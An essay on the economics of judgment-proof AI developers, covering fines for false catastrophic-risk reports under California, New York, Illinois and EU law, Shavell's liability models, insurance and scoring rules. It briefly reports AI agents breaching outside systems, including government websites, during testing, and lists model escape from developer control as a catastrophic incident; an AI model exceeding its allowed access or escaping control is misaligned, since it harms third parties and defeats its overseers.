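# Judgment-proofness and the limits of financial incentives for honest AI risk reporting

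## What AI developers must report and what a false report costs them

A person or company is judgment-proof when it could not pay in full the damages or penalties a court might order. Economists who study accident law have worked on this problem since the 1980s. It now matters for AI because California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all rely on fines to make developers of the most capable AI models report their models' dangers truthfully.

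Suppose a developer's own researchers put the chance that its new model will contribute to a catastrophe at 1 percent, but the company reports 0.1 percent. If the state proves that the report was false, the company pays a fine, which California caps at $1 million per violation. Otherwise, the company pays no fine and sells the model. If the catastrophe happens, the injured can sue for far more than $1 million, but they can collect only what the company owns.

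Understating the probability of a catastrophe tenfold can make an unacceptable model look acceptable. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, treats a developer's precautions as adequate only if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 billion and the anticipated benefits come to $500 million. A developer that reports a 1 percent probability as 0.1 percent reduces the calculated expected loss from $1 billion to $100 million, so a model that should fail the test passes.

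### What a risk report contains and who reads it

A risk report is a developer's statement to a regulator or the public about the catastrophic risk of its models. American legislators define catastrophic risk in roughly the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The text of the FRONTIER Act lists ways such an incident could happen, including help with a biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

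Developers report in several documents. A safety framework sets out how the company will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds one. A transparency report accompanies each new model and gives the results of the risk assessment. The company publishes both on its website. A confidential summary covers the models the company uses internally, which may be stronger than any it sells. In California, the company sends this summary to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, normally every three months. The company also files an incident report when something goes wrong, such as the theft of a model.

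California's law does not require any of these documents to give a single probability, and neither do the reporting provisions of the FRONTIER bill. The developer reports its assessments and their results, which can be as vague as a finding that the model stays below the company's own threshold. A developer that understates its risk would therefore be more likely to choose an easy test or leave out a worrying one, and would rarely report a wrong number.

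Regulators accept the developer's word for much of this because they have little other evidence. The developer trained the model, ran the tests and knows how its staff use it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should carry out its law, describe an evidence dilemma: AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong practices, while late rules leave the public exposed. California responded by letting the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and by giving public bodies the power to verify those disclosures. Outsiders will see less than the regulator. The FRONTIER bill, for example, would let a developer black out trade secrets and security details in its published report if it sent the Commerce Department a complete copy.

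### Duties and fines now in law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, as the trade outlet The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The state deadlines and most of the state fines below come from *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology-policy think tank. The European entries come from Articles 55, 91 and 101 of the AI Act.

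| Law | Main reporting duties | Trigger | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency report, incident report | Release of a new or substantially modified model; discovery of an incident (15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury) | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same documents | As in California, but 72 hours for incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
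| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same documents, plus an outside audit | As in New York | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | Assessment of systemic risk, incident report, answers to the Commission's requests | Marketing a model with systemic risk; a serious incident; a formal request | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state ceilings are low compared with the harm they concern. A fine of $1 million is a thousandth of the property damage at which a risk starts to count as catastrophic. The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The European ceiling rises with a company's turnover and is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

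It is unclear whether a single false report counts as one violation or many. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, set a maximum of $1 million per violation and treated each day as a separate violation. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws do not clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day, so a state might be able to punish several violations on the same day. The FRONTIER Act text keeps the daily rule. A false report left uncorrected for a year would expose the company to $365 million if a court counted every day as a violation, but to $1 million if it counted only the day of publication.

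### When a report counts as false

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Only large developers can be fined, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. Governor Hochul's December 2025 announcement of New York's RAISE Act also listed false statements among the grounds for a fine.

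The federal bill would cover fewer false statements. In the July text, a developer may not "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement, or convey a false impression, in the transparency report that accompanies a new model. This ban would not cover careless falsehoods. By its wording, it also would not cover false statements in the confidential summaries of internal use that large developers would send to the Commerce Department every three months, although the general federal crime of lying to a government agency would still cover those. False registration data, such as a wrong list of owners, would cost a developer $10,000 a day. European law is stricter about carelessness. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

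All of these rules are hard to enforce against the developer that believed the risk was 1 percent and reported 0.1 percent. The state has to show that the report was false when the company made it. A year without a catastrophe proves almost nothing, since a model with a 1 percent risk will usually cause none. A catastrophe would not prove the report false either, because events with a 0.1 percent chance do sometimes happen. The proof has to come from inside the company, in a memo, a test result or an employee's testimony. If some researchers thought the risk was 1 percent and others 0.1 percent, the company can defend the lower figure as a reasonable view held in good faith. Employees are probably the most likely source of proof. Both SB 53 and SB 315 protect whistleblowers and, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, require developers to give staff a way to raise concerns anonymously inside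 the company.

### Fines for false statements and liability for harm

The state can seek a fine for a false report even if no one has been hurt, but it must prove that the report was false, and the statute caps the amount. Injured people can sue the developer for damages without proving that it lied, but only after the harm has happened, and in practice they can collect no more than the developer's wealth.

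Liability for the harm itself takes two main forms. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it took less than the required care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a hospital's computers although its developer had tested it as thoroughly as the law requires. The hospital would lose a negligence case but win under strict liability. The private 1 percent estimate would be valuable evidence in a negligence case that the developer knew of the danger, but the hospital could win without it under strict liability.

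Congress has passed no statute on who pays when an AI agent causes harm, so victims rely mostly on general state law on negligence and defective products. State legislators have recently focused on reporting instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills shifted from liability towards transparency after the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

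In September 2026, AI companies disclosed new cases of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during testing (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

Several federal proposals now deal with liability, reporting or both. The draft CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan put forward in October, would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Easier lawsuits make a developer more likely to pay damages but don't increase the amount it can pay. A separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would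 let Washington block unsafe models*). Negligence claims usually start from a duty of care, so that draft seems to point towards negligence liability. It would also override state AI laws.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, combines reporting duties with liability. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promised mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties for violations, but they gave no penalty amounts and did not single out false reports. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This sounds closer to strict liability than to negligence, since a model can do unintended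 things even if its developer takes every care, but much would depend on the final wording. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who co-led the July version and has not formally joined the new one. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three main bills in Congress and note that it sets no binding federal safety standards. The third bill is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the state fines would probably remain.

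These proposals also don't seem to require developers to set money aside in advance. Section 4 of the July FRONTIER Act text, which contains the reporting duties and the fines for breaking them, doesn't require a bond or insurance. Neither requirement appears in the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act or in Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills. SB 53 and the EU AI Act impose no such requirement on developers today.

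### Limited liability and bankruptcy

A corporation owns its own property and owes its own debts. Under limited liability, shareholders lose at most what they invested if the company cannot pay those debts. Someone who bought $10,000 of shares could lose all of it, but the company's creditors cannot take her house. The same rule protects a founder's personal wealth, even if he has a billion dollars outside the company.

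Bankruptcy is the court procedure for a company that cannot pay its debts. Sometimes the company keeps operating under a court-approved plan. In a US liquidation, a trustee sells the company's assets and pays its creditors in a fixed order. Lenders with collateral take the proceeds of that collateral. Next come the costs of the case and certain debts such as wages and taxes. Ordinary creditors, including most people with claims for damages, then share what remains in proportion to their claims. Fines that compensate nobody for a loss rank behind them, and shareholders come last.

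Suppose the developer that reported 0.1 percent has $10 billion in assets and owes $4 billion to lenders with collateral, and the catastrophe causes $100 billion of damage. Leaving aside the costs of the case and the priority debts, its reachable assets, meaning what a court could collect for the injured, are $6 billion. The injured receive six cents for each dollar of harm. The state collects nothing on its $1 million fine, because the injured are paid first. The shareholders lose only their shares. The company would have paid the injured the same $6 billion if the catastrophe had caused only $6 billion of damage.

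## Why penalties above a firm's assets do not deter

A company that would pay $6 billion whether it caused $6 billion or $100 billion of harm has no financial reason to treat the larger catastrophe as worse. In *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), Summers compared how strict liability and negligence work against people who cannot pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, added insurance and the decision whether to take up a dangerous activity at all. Most later work starts from Shavell's model.

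### How much care a company takes

In the model, a company spends x on precautions, which we call care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the dollar before. L is the harm an accident would cause, and y is the company's reachable assets. We assume for now that liability is strict, that victims always sue, and that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it considers a 1 percent chance of losing $100 exactly as bad as a certain loss of $1.

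If a company spends x on precautions, an accident causing harm L happens with probability p(x), so the expected cost to society is x + p(x)L. Efficient care is the x that minimises this sum. A company with assets of at least L bears the whole sum, so it chooses efficient care. A company with assets y below L pays only y after an accident, so it minimises x + p(x)y, which does not depend on L.

Suppose a company that spends x million dollars on care has a probability p(x) = 1/(10 + x) of an accident. That probability is 10 percent if it spends nothing, 5 percent if it spends $10 million, and 1 percent if it spends $90 million. An accident would cause $10 billion of harm. Each extra $1 million of care reduces the probability by about 1/(10 + x)², so it is worth spending more until (10 + x)² equals the harm in millions, 10,000. Efficient care is therefore $90 million. A company with only $y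 million in assets stops when (10 + x)² equals y, so it spends √y − 10 million dollars.

| Company's assets | Spending on care | Probability of an accident | Care plus what the company expects to pay | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $90 million | 1.0% | $190 million | $190 million |
| $4.9 billion | $60 million | 1.4% | $130 million | $203 million |
| $2.5 billion | $40 million | 2.0% | $90 million | $240 million |
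| $900 million | $20 million | 3.3% | $50 million | $353 million |
| $400 million | $10 million | 5.0% | $30 million | $510 million |
| $100 million | nothing | 10.0% | $10 million | $1 billion |

The company with $2.5 billion spends less than half the efficient amount and is twice as likely to have an accident. The company with $100 million spends nothing, which fits Shavell's general result that care is zero below some level of assets and rises with assets above it. If a legislature doubled the damages for this accident to $20 billion, the company with $2.5 billion would still lose $2.5 billion, so it would still spend $40 million.

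Larger penalties do help with a different problem: some wrongdoers are never sued. If victims sue only one in four of the companies that harm them, courts can restore the incentive by awarding four times the harm, as Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents*. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that economists had often treated this problem and judgment-proofness as one. The chance of escaping a lawsuit reduces every expected payment by the same proportion, while limited assets cap what a company can pay, so quadrupled damages work only on a company that can pay four times the harm.

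There is a partial exception when accidents vary in size. Suppose nine accidents in ten cause $100 million of harm and the tenth causes $10 billion. The average harm is $1.09 billion, but a company with $2 billion would pay only $290 million on average, because it cannot pay the full $10 billion. A court could make up the difference by charging the company $1.09 billion after every accident. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows that this fully restores the incentive for care as long as the company can afford the average. The serious drawback is that a company that pays the same after every accident gains nothing by keeping an accident small.

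Companies also have reasons to take care besides legal liability. If the likely victims are customers who can see how risky a product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one, and Shavell's 2005 survey shows that a company may then take efficient care with no liability at all. This doesn't protect people who aren't customers, because they have no price to bargain over, and they would probably be most of the victims of a catastrophe.

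### Too much of the risky activity

A company decides both whether to do something dangerous and how carefully to do it. Shavell's example is an electric utility that could build a nuclear plant. An accident might cause billions of dollars of losses, but the utility has only $100 million, so it may build the nuclear plant even when a coal plant would be cheaper once expected accident losses are counted.

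In the model, a company goes ahead if its benefit from the activity is greater than x + p(x)y, the cost of care plus the expected payment. Suppose the company with $2.5 billion has a project worth $150 million. Care costs $40 million and the expected payment is $50 million, so the company expects to gain $60 million and goes ahead. But the expected harm is $200 million, so after counting the cost of care, society loses $90 million on average.

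Even if the company spent the efficient amount on care, $90 million, the expected harm would be $100 million, and the total of $190 million would still exceed the project's value. The company should therefore not undertake the project, but an inspector who checked only its precautions would miss this.

### Why negligence works better than strict liability

Suppose the liability rule is negligence and the required care is the efficient $90 million. The company with $4.9 billion can spend $90 million and avoid liability, or it can spend $60 million and expect to pay another $70 million in damages, for a total of $130 million, so it complies. Under strict liability it would spend only $60 million, because extra care would reduce the chance of a lawsuit without eliminating it.

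This works down to assets of $2.5 billion, a quarter of the harm. At that level, meeting the standard and being careless both cost the company $90 million, and below it being careless is cheaper. The company with $900 million expects to bear only $50 million if it ignores the standard, so it spends $20 million on care, just as it would under strict liability. Shavell proves that companies always switch to efficient care at some level of assets below L, although how far below depends on the activity.

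A lower standard can lead a poor company to take more care. Ganuza and Gomez (2004), in *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability*, prove this for a company that would ignore the efficient standard. If the court required slightly less than $50 million of care from the company with $900 million, complying would be cheaper than the $50 million it would otherwise expect to bear. Its spending on care would rise from $20 million to almost $50 million, and the chance of an accident would fall from 3.3 percent to about 1.7 percent. But the court would have to set the standard according to each company's wealth and ask less of the companies least able to pay for the harm.

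Negligence also does nothing to discourage the activity itself. A careful company doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so the company with $4.9 billion would go ahead with any project worth more than $90 million. Under strict liability, the project would have to be worth more than $130 million. A project worth $120 million would therefore go ahead only under negligence, at an average loss to society of $70 million. The better rule for a company like this depends on whether carelessness or the activity itself is the larger problem.

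The case for negligence is weaker still if courts excuse a careless company for accidents that would have happened even with proper care. If the company with $4.9 billion spends $60 million on care, its accident probability is about 1.43 percent, compared with 1 percent if it met the standard. If it pays only for the extra 0.43 percentage points, its expected payment falls from $70 million to $21 million. Its total cost is then $81 million, less than the $90 million cost of complying, so the company is careless again. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that under this version of negligence, the company in the basic model takes exactly the care it would take under strict liability. In practice, a court may be unable to tell which accidents proper care would have prevented. If the court asks whether carelessness was more likely than not the cause, this company would never pay, because 70 percent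 of its accidents would have happened anyway.

This objection seems serious for new technologies. A court can fairly easily decide whether a missing guard rail caused a fall, but it would find it much harder to decide whether an extra month of testing would have prevented a new kind of accident.

### Why the company does not buy insurance

Insurance could in principle solve the problem, since an insurer can pay what the company cannot. But a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If he buys full cover, seven-tenths of his premium goes toward the $70,000 he would not have paid without insurance, which benefits the victims rather than him.

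The same holds for the company with $2.5 billion. Without insurance, it spends $40 million on care and expects to lose $50 million, for a total of $90 million. Suppose an insurer can observe how careful the company is and offers to cover the full $10 billion for a premium equal to the expected claims. The company would then find it worthwhile to spend $90 million on care, the socially efficient amount, and its premium would be $100 million. Its total cost would be $190 million, which is $100 million more than without insurance.

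In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral company with assets below L, the loss it could cause, never buys liability insurance. A risk-averse company, which would pay to avoid uncertainty, buys no insurance if its assets are below a critical level and full cover if they are above it. If the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is, the critical level is higher, and companies above it buy only partial cover, because full cover would leave them no reason to be careful. Big companies are probably closer to the risk-neutral case, since their shareholders can spread their money over many firms and so don't need any one of them to be insured.

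A company that meets the negligence standard has even less reason to insure, since it expects to owe nothing. Shavell notes that this changes if courts sometimes misjudge who was careful. A risk-averse company might then buy some insurance against being wrongly found negligent.

### Precautions that limit the damage

The precautions discussed so far make an accident less likely, but others make it less harmful. For example, an AI developer can reduce the chance of an accident by testing a model for dangerous behaviour before release, and can limit the damage by building a system to shut down every copy quickly. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest found that a lack of assets affects these two kinds of precaution differently.

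When a precaution reduces the harm from an accident but not its likelihood, the company takes either the efficient amount of precaution or none. Suppose the chance of an accident is fixed at 1 percent, and a $20 million shutdown system would reduce the harm from $10 billion to $4 billion. The system is worth building because it reduces the expected harm by $60 million. A company with $5 billion that builds it would expect to lose $60 million, made up of the $20 million cost and $40 million in expected damages. Without the system, an accident would bankrupt the company, but its expected loss is only 1 percent of $5 billion, or $50 million. So it doesn't build the system, even though it could pay the full $4 billion in damages if it did. Building the system would be cheaper for the company only if it had more than $6 billion.

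Some precautions reduce both the chance of an accident and the harm it causes. For example, a motorist who slows down is less likely to hit someone and does less damage if he does. A company with enough assets takes efficient care with these precautions, but a poorer one takes too little, and the fewer assets it has, the less care it takes.

A company that chooses the two kinds of precaution separately may spend too much on one and neglect the other. Suppose that x in the formula p(x) = 1/(10 + x) now stands for spending on testing, and that a shutdown system costing $40 million would reduce the harm from $10 billion to $2.5 billion. The efficient plan is to build the system and spend $40 million on testing, for a total cost of $130 million, including $50 million in expected harm. A company with $3.6 billion in assets does better for itself by leaving out the system and spending $50 million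 on testing. Its expected payment is then $60 million and its total cost $110 million. It spends more than the efficient amount on testing because, without the system, an accident would cost it all $3.6 billion rather than $2.5 billion. Someone who looked only at its testing would think the company unusually careful, even though the expected harm to others has more than tripled, from $50 million to $167 million.

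Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that negligence does better than strict liability for all of these kinds of precaution. For the shutdown system, however, a court would have to include it in the standard of care and notice that it was missing. They also do not consider the defense that the accident would have happened anyway.

### When care uses up the company's assets

Shavell assumed that spending on care does not reduce what the company has left to pay victims. That is reasonable if care means paying attention, but most corporate precautions cost money. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that when a company pays for care out of the assets it would use to pay victims, it may take too little care or too much.

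Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, point out that if an accident bankrupts a company, it would have lost the money it spent on care anyway. If p(x) is the probability of an accident when the company spends x on care, each dollar of care therefore costs it only 1 − p(x) dollars on average, and the victims bear the rest through lower compensation. A company with initial assets y then minimises x + p(x)(y − x). A large enough discount on care can outweigh the fact that the company doesn't pay for all the harm.

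The discount is tiny for unlikely accidents. At a 1 percent probability, it is one cent on the dollar. In the example, the company with $2.5 billion would spend about $40.1 million instead of $40 million. It would spend more than the efficient $90 million only if its assets were between about $9.99 billion and $10.09 billion, and the excess would be at most half a million dollars. The asset level at which negligence produces efficient care rises only from $2.5 billion to $2.54 billion. Shavell, in a later survey, also dismisses excessive care when accidents are unlikely. Beard's result matters more for a company that is quite likely to have a ruinous accident.

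In *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) combined this change with the different kinds of precaution and found that a company may take too much of a precaution that makes accidents less likely, but never too much of one that only limits the damage. A company without enough assets would still leave out the shutdown system.

*The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) raises a different objection to Beard's result, which requires the company to leave spare money where victims could take it after an accident. A company run for its shareholders would pay that money out as dividends before any accident. Each dollar of care would then cost the shareholders a full dollar of dividends, so the discount would disappear and the company would take too little care, as Shavell concluded. The objection seems right for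 money a company doesn't need, but it is weaker for a company keeping cash to build something, since it can't pay that cash out without giving up the project.

Their wider point is more troubling, because it means that a company partly chooses y. After Congress effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that owned one ship each, so that spill victims could claim only against that ship. Van ’t Veld and colleagues cite figures showing that single-ship companies owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991. Much of that rise may have come before the law, so the figures don't show how much of it the law caused. But some companies planned around the liability quite openly. A Texas oil trader, Kyle McAlister, offered to buy refiners' oil and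 own it until it reached their plants, charging at least 10 cents a barrel to take on the liability.

### Shavell's remedies

Shavell discussed several ways to deal with companies that cannot pay. The state can require liability insurance, which makes companies pay for the expected harm but may weaken their care if insurers cannot observe it. It can set a minimum asset requirement, which he returned to in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), but this shuts out some companies that do worthwhile business and could pay for the expected harm. Extended liability makes a parent company or another connected party pay too, which helps if that party has money and can control the company. Safety regulation can require precautions directly, but the regulator has to know which ones are needed, and a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm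 that remains. Criminal sanctions, especially prison, can deter people who have little money to lose, but they are costly to impose. In his 2005 survey Shavell added a tax equal to the expected harm. A company with $100,000 cannot pay for $1 million of damage, but it can pay $10,000 in advance for a 1 percent chance of causing it. He thought the flaws in the individual remedies were a reason to use several together.

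## How limited assets cap the incentive to report risk honestly

Shavell's result that a company ignores liability above its assets applies to fines as well as damages. But the amounts needed can be very different, because damages have to make care worthwhile, while a fine for a false report only has to make the lie unprofitable.

### The honesty condition

Let G be the gain from understatement, which is what a developer earns or avoids losing by reporting a lower risk than it believes. Let q be the detection probability, the chance that the state proves the report false and punishes the developer. S is the penalty the law sets, and A is the developer's reachable assets at the time of judgment. We assume for now that the developer is risk-neutral and that the state never punishes an honest report.

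A developer that lies gains G and expects to pay q times S, or q times A if it cannot pay all of S. A developer that reports honestly gains nothing and pays nothing. Honesty therefore pays only if

q × (the smaller of S and A) ≥ G.

A legislature can raise S, but raising it above A does not strengthen the incentive to report honestly. Even when S equals A, the penalty deters dishonest reporting only if the developer has assets of at least G/q. The table applies this threshold to a gain of $20 billion.

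| Detection probability | Reachable assets needed | Assets needed apart from the gain, if the developer still holds all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $22 billion | $2 billion |
| 0.5 | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 0.1 | $200 billion | $180 billion |
| 0.01 | $2 trillion | $1.98 trillion |

The last column matters because A includes whatever remains of the gain when the court gives judgment. If the developer has paid the $20 billion out to shareholders, or spent it on a training run that produced nothing it can sell, the whole amount has to come from other assets.

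For now, the fines in American state law limit the incentive to report honestly far more than developers' assets do. Even if California caught every false report, a $1 million fine would deter only lies worth up to $1 million to the developer. Legislators could therefore strengthen the incentive a good deal by raising fines, up to the limit of what developers can pay.

Court errors make the condition harder to meet. If an honest developer still has a 2 percent chance of losing A through a wrong verdict, honesty lowers that chance from q to 2 percent instead of to zero. At a detection probability of 0.1, the assets needed rise from $200 billion to $250 billion.

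Limited assets also restrict a well-known way to save money on enforcement. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that because catching offenders is expensive, the state should catch fewer of them and fine them more. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) restates his argument that if the fine is below the maximum, the state can raise it, catch fewer people and deter just as many. In the example, a $200 billion fine with a 10 percent chance of detection deters as well as a $40 billion fine with a 50 percent chance, but only if the developer has $200 billion. To deter a developer with $50 billion equally well, the state would have to catch it at least 40 percent of the time.

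### What a regulator can charge for an honest report of high risk

Kaplow and Shavell study people who have done something harmful and must decide whether to admit it. Those who admit it pay a fixed charge, while those who keep quiet pay a larger fine if an inspector examines them. A person admits the harm only if the charge is no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of being examined. The fine cannot exceed a maximum, which can be interpreted as the person's wealth.

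For an AI developer, the charge is everything that an honest report of high risk would cost it, such as a delayed release or expensive safeguards. The developer avoids these costs by understating the risk, so the charge equals the gain from understatement. If the developer has $50 billion and the detection probability is 0.1, the expected penalty for lying is at most $5 billion, and lying becomes the better choice once an honest report of high risk costs more than that. A more lenient regulator would get more honest reports but would do less in response to them.

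When there are several degrees of harm to report, Kaplow and Shavell find that the state should impose the largest possible penalty for any lie and examine most often the people who report the least harm. Suppose a developer with $100 billion would lose $20 billion by reporting high risk, $10 billion by reporting medium risk and nothing by reporting low risk. By their formula, the state has to examine 20 percent of low-risk reports and 11 percent of medium-risk reports. It doesn't need to examine high-risk reports, because no developer gains by exaggerating its risk.

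The maximum penalty gives a developer no reason to keep a lie small. If the developer would lose everything for reporting a 1 percent risk as 0.9 percent, it may as well report 0.1 percent. This problem does not arise in Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme because nobody lies under it, but some real companies surely would.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that inspectors can find out what a person did, but an inspector of a risk report may be unable to tell whether the developer's honest estimate was 1 percent or 0.1 percent. They suggest several reasons why people fail to report truthfully: the discount for admitting an act may be too small, people may underestimate the penalty or not know that they have broken a rule, and some know that the state is unlikely to catch them. The last reason seems especially relevant to AI developers, because a developer whose researchers discuss worrying results only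 in conversation knows that it is less likely than average to be caught.

### Why honesty may need less money than full deterrence

The honesty condition does not depend on the size of the catastrophe. If a model could cause $1 trillion of harm, strict liability would produce efficient care only from a developer with about $1 trillion in assets. If the developer would gain $20 billion by misreporting and the detection probability is 0.5, honest reporting requires only $40 billion in assets. So the state may be able to get honest reports even where damages cannot deter the harm, and a regulator with an honest report could then require precautions that the developer would not have chosen.

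The assets needed to make honest reporting worthwhile can exceed the harm. If the detection probability is 0.1 and a catastrophe would cause $100 billion in harm, the developer needs $200 billion in assets. Greater harm can also raise this requirement indirectly. A regulator would probably put stricter limits on a model that could kill a million people than on one that could kill a hundred, which would increase the gain from hiding the risk.

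### Penalties based on the gain and on the harm

A legislature could base the fine on what the developer gained or on the harm its lie made more likely. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell 1993) strongly favors harm for ordinary wrongdoing. Suppose someone gains $1,000 from an act that causes $200,000 of harm. If the court estimates his gain at $950 and fines him that amount, he still makes a profit of $50. A fine based on the harm would deter him even if the court's estimate of the harm were badly wrong.

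In one example, a million people have gains and harms that each range from $1 to $100. When courts misjudge both by up to $1, penalties based on gain reduce social welfare by 32 percent compared with no errors, while penalties based on harm reduce it by less than 1 percent. Even if errors about harm reach $25, penalties based on harm reduce social welfare by only 4 percent.

The argument is less convincing for false risk reports. Usually no harm has happened yet, so a court would have to base the fine on expected harm. Reporting a 1 percent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe as 0.1 percent hides $9 billion of expected harm, and a fine of that size would not deter a developer that gained $20 billion from the false report. If the catastrophe has already happened, a fine based on the $1 trillion of harm would take everything the developer has.

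The fine for a false report should therefore be based on the gain, but it has to be larger than the gain because the state will miss some lies. If the gain is $20 billion and the detection probability is 0.5, the fine must be at least $40 billion. If a court put the gain at $19 billion and doubled it, the developer would expect to pay $19 billion and come out $1 billion ahead. Polinsky and Shavell suggest adding a margin to a gain-based penalty to cover such errors. A 20 percent margin would raise the fine to $45.6 billion and make the lie unprofitable again, provided the developer had that much. Polinsky and Shavell also note that US racketeering law limits one kind of fine to twice the gain. That limit is too low whenever the detection probability is below 0.5.

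### When only the catastrophe exposes the lie

If no employee talks and no investigator finds a memo, a lie may stay hidden until the model causes the catastrophe. The probability of detection is then at most the probability of the catastrophe, which the developer would put at its private estimate of 1 percent, not the 0.1 percent it published. If the developer gained $20 billion by lying, a penalty would deter the lie only if the developer had at least $2 trillion in reachable assets.

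Even that is too optimistic, because the state would still need evidence from inside the company to prove the lie, and both the company and the courts would have to survive the catastrophe. If there is an even chance that both survive, the detection probability falls to 0.5 percent and the assets needed double to $4 trillion. If the catastrophe would destroy organised government, the detection probability is zero and the size of the fine is irrelevant.

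Damages owed to the injured may leave a developer with nothing to pay the fine for lying about risk, but they can still punish the lie if the regulator would have kept the model off the market after an honest report. In that case, the developer loses its assets only because it lied. But if the developer would have released the model even after an honest report, the victims could take all its assets under strict liability whether or not it had lied, so lying would add nothing to its losses.

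### Scoring rules with a limited stake

A regulator could avoid having to prove that a developer lied by making the developer's payment depend on the probability it reports and on what then happens. A formula for such payments is called a scoring rule. It is proper if a forecaster can do no better on average than to report the probability it believes. A simple example is the squared-error rule, under which the forecaster stakes an amount A and pays A times the squared difference between its report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

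Suppose the developer stakes $10 billion and believes the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent.

| Outcome | Probability | Charge if it reports 1 percent | Charge if it reports 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1% | $9.801 billion | $9.980 billion |
| No catastrophe | 99% | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Average | | $99.00 million | $99.81 million |

The lie costs the developer $810,000 on average. In general, a developer that believes the risk is p but reports r loses an average of A(p − r)². Squaring shrinks small differences, so the penalty for understating a rare event's probability tenfold is very small.

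Other proper rules create a stronger incentive to report honestly, but none can raise it above p times A. Under any proper rule, understating the risk never raises the charge if the catastrophe does not happen, and raises it by at most A if it does. The developer thinks the catastrophe has a probability of p, so it expects to lose at most pA by understating the risk. In the example, that is 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million.

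In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for the proper rule that gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to gather information when payments must stay within fixed limits. For a single event, their best rule amounts to a choice between two bets. Suppose the regulator sets a threshold of 0.5 percent and the stake is again $10 billion. A developer that reports a risk below the threshold loses $10 billion if the catastrophe happens and nothing otherwise. A developer that reports a risk above it pays about $50 million if the catastrophe doesn't happen and nothing if it does. The developer that believes the risk is 1 percent expects to lose $100 million on the first bet and just under $50 million on the second, so it expects lying to cost it about $50 million.

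If the regulator lowered the threshold to 0.1 percent, the lie would cost the developer about $90 million, the most that any proper rule can make it cost with this stake. But a gain of $20 billion is more than 200 times as large. To offset that gain, the developer would have to stake about $2.2 trillion under the best rule and $247 trillion under the squared-error rule.

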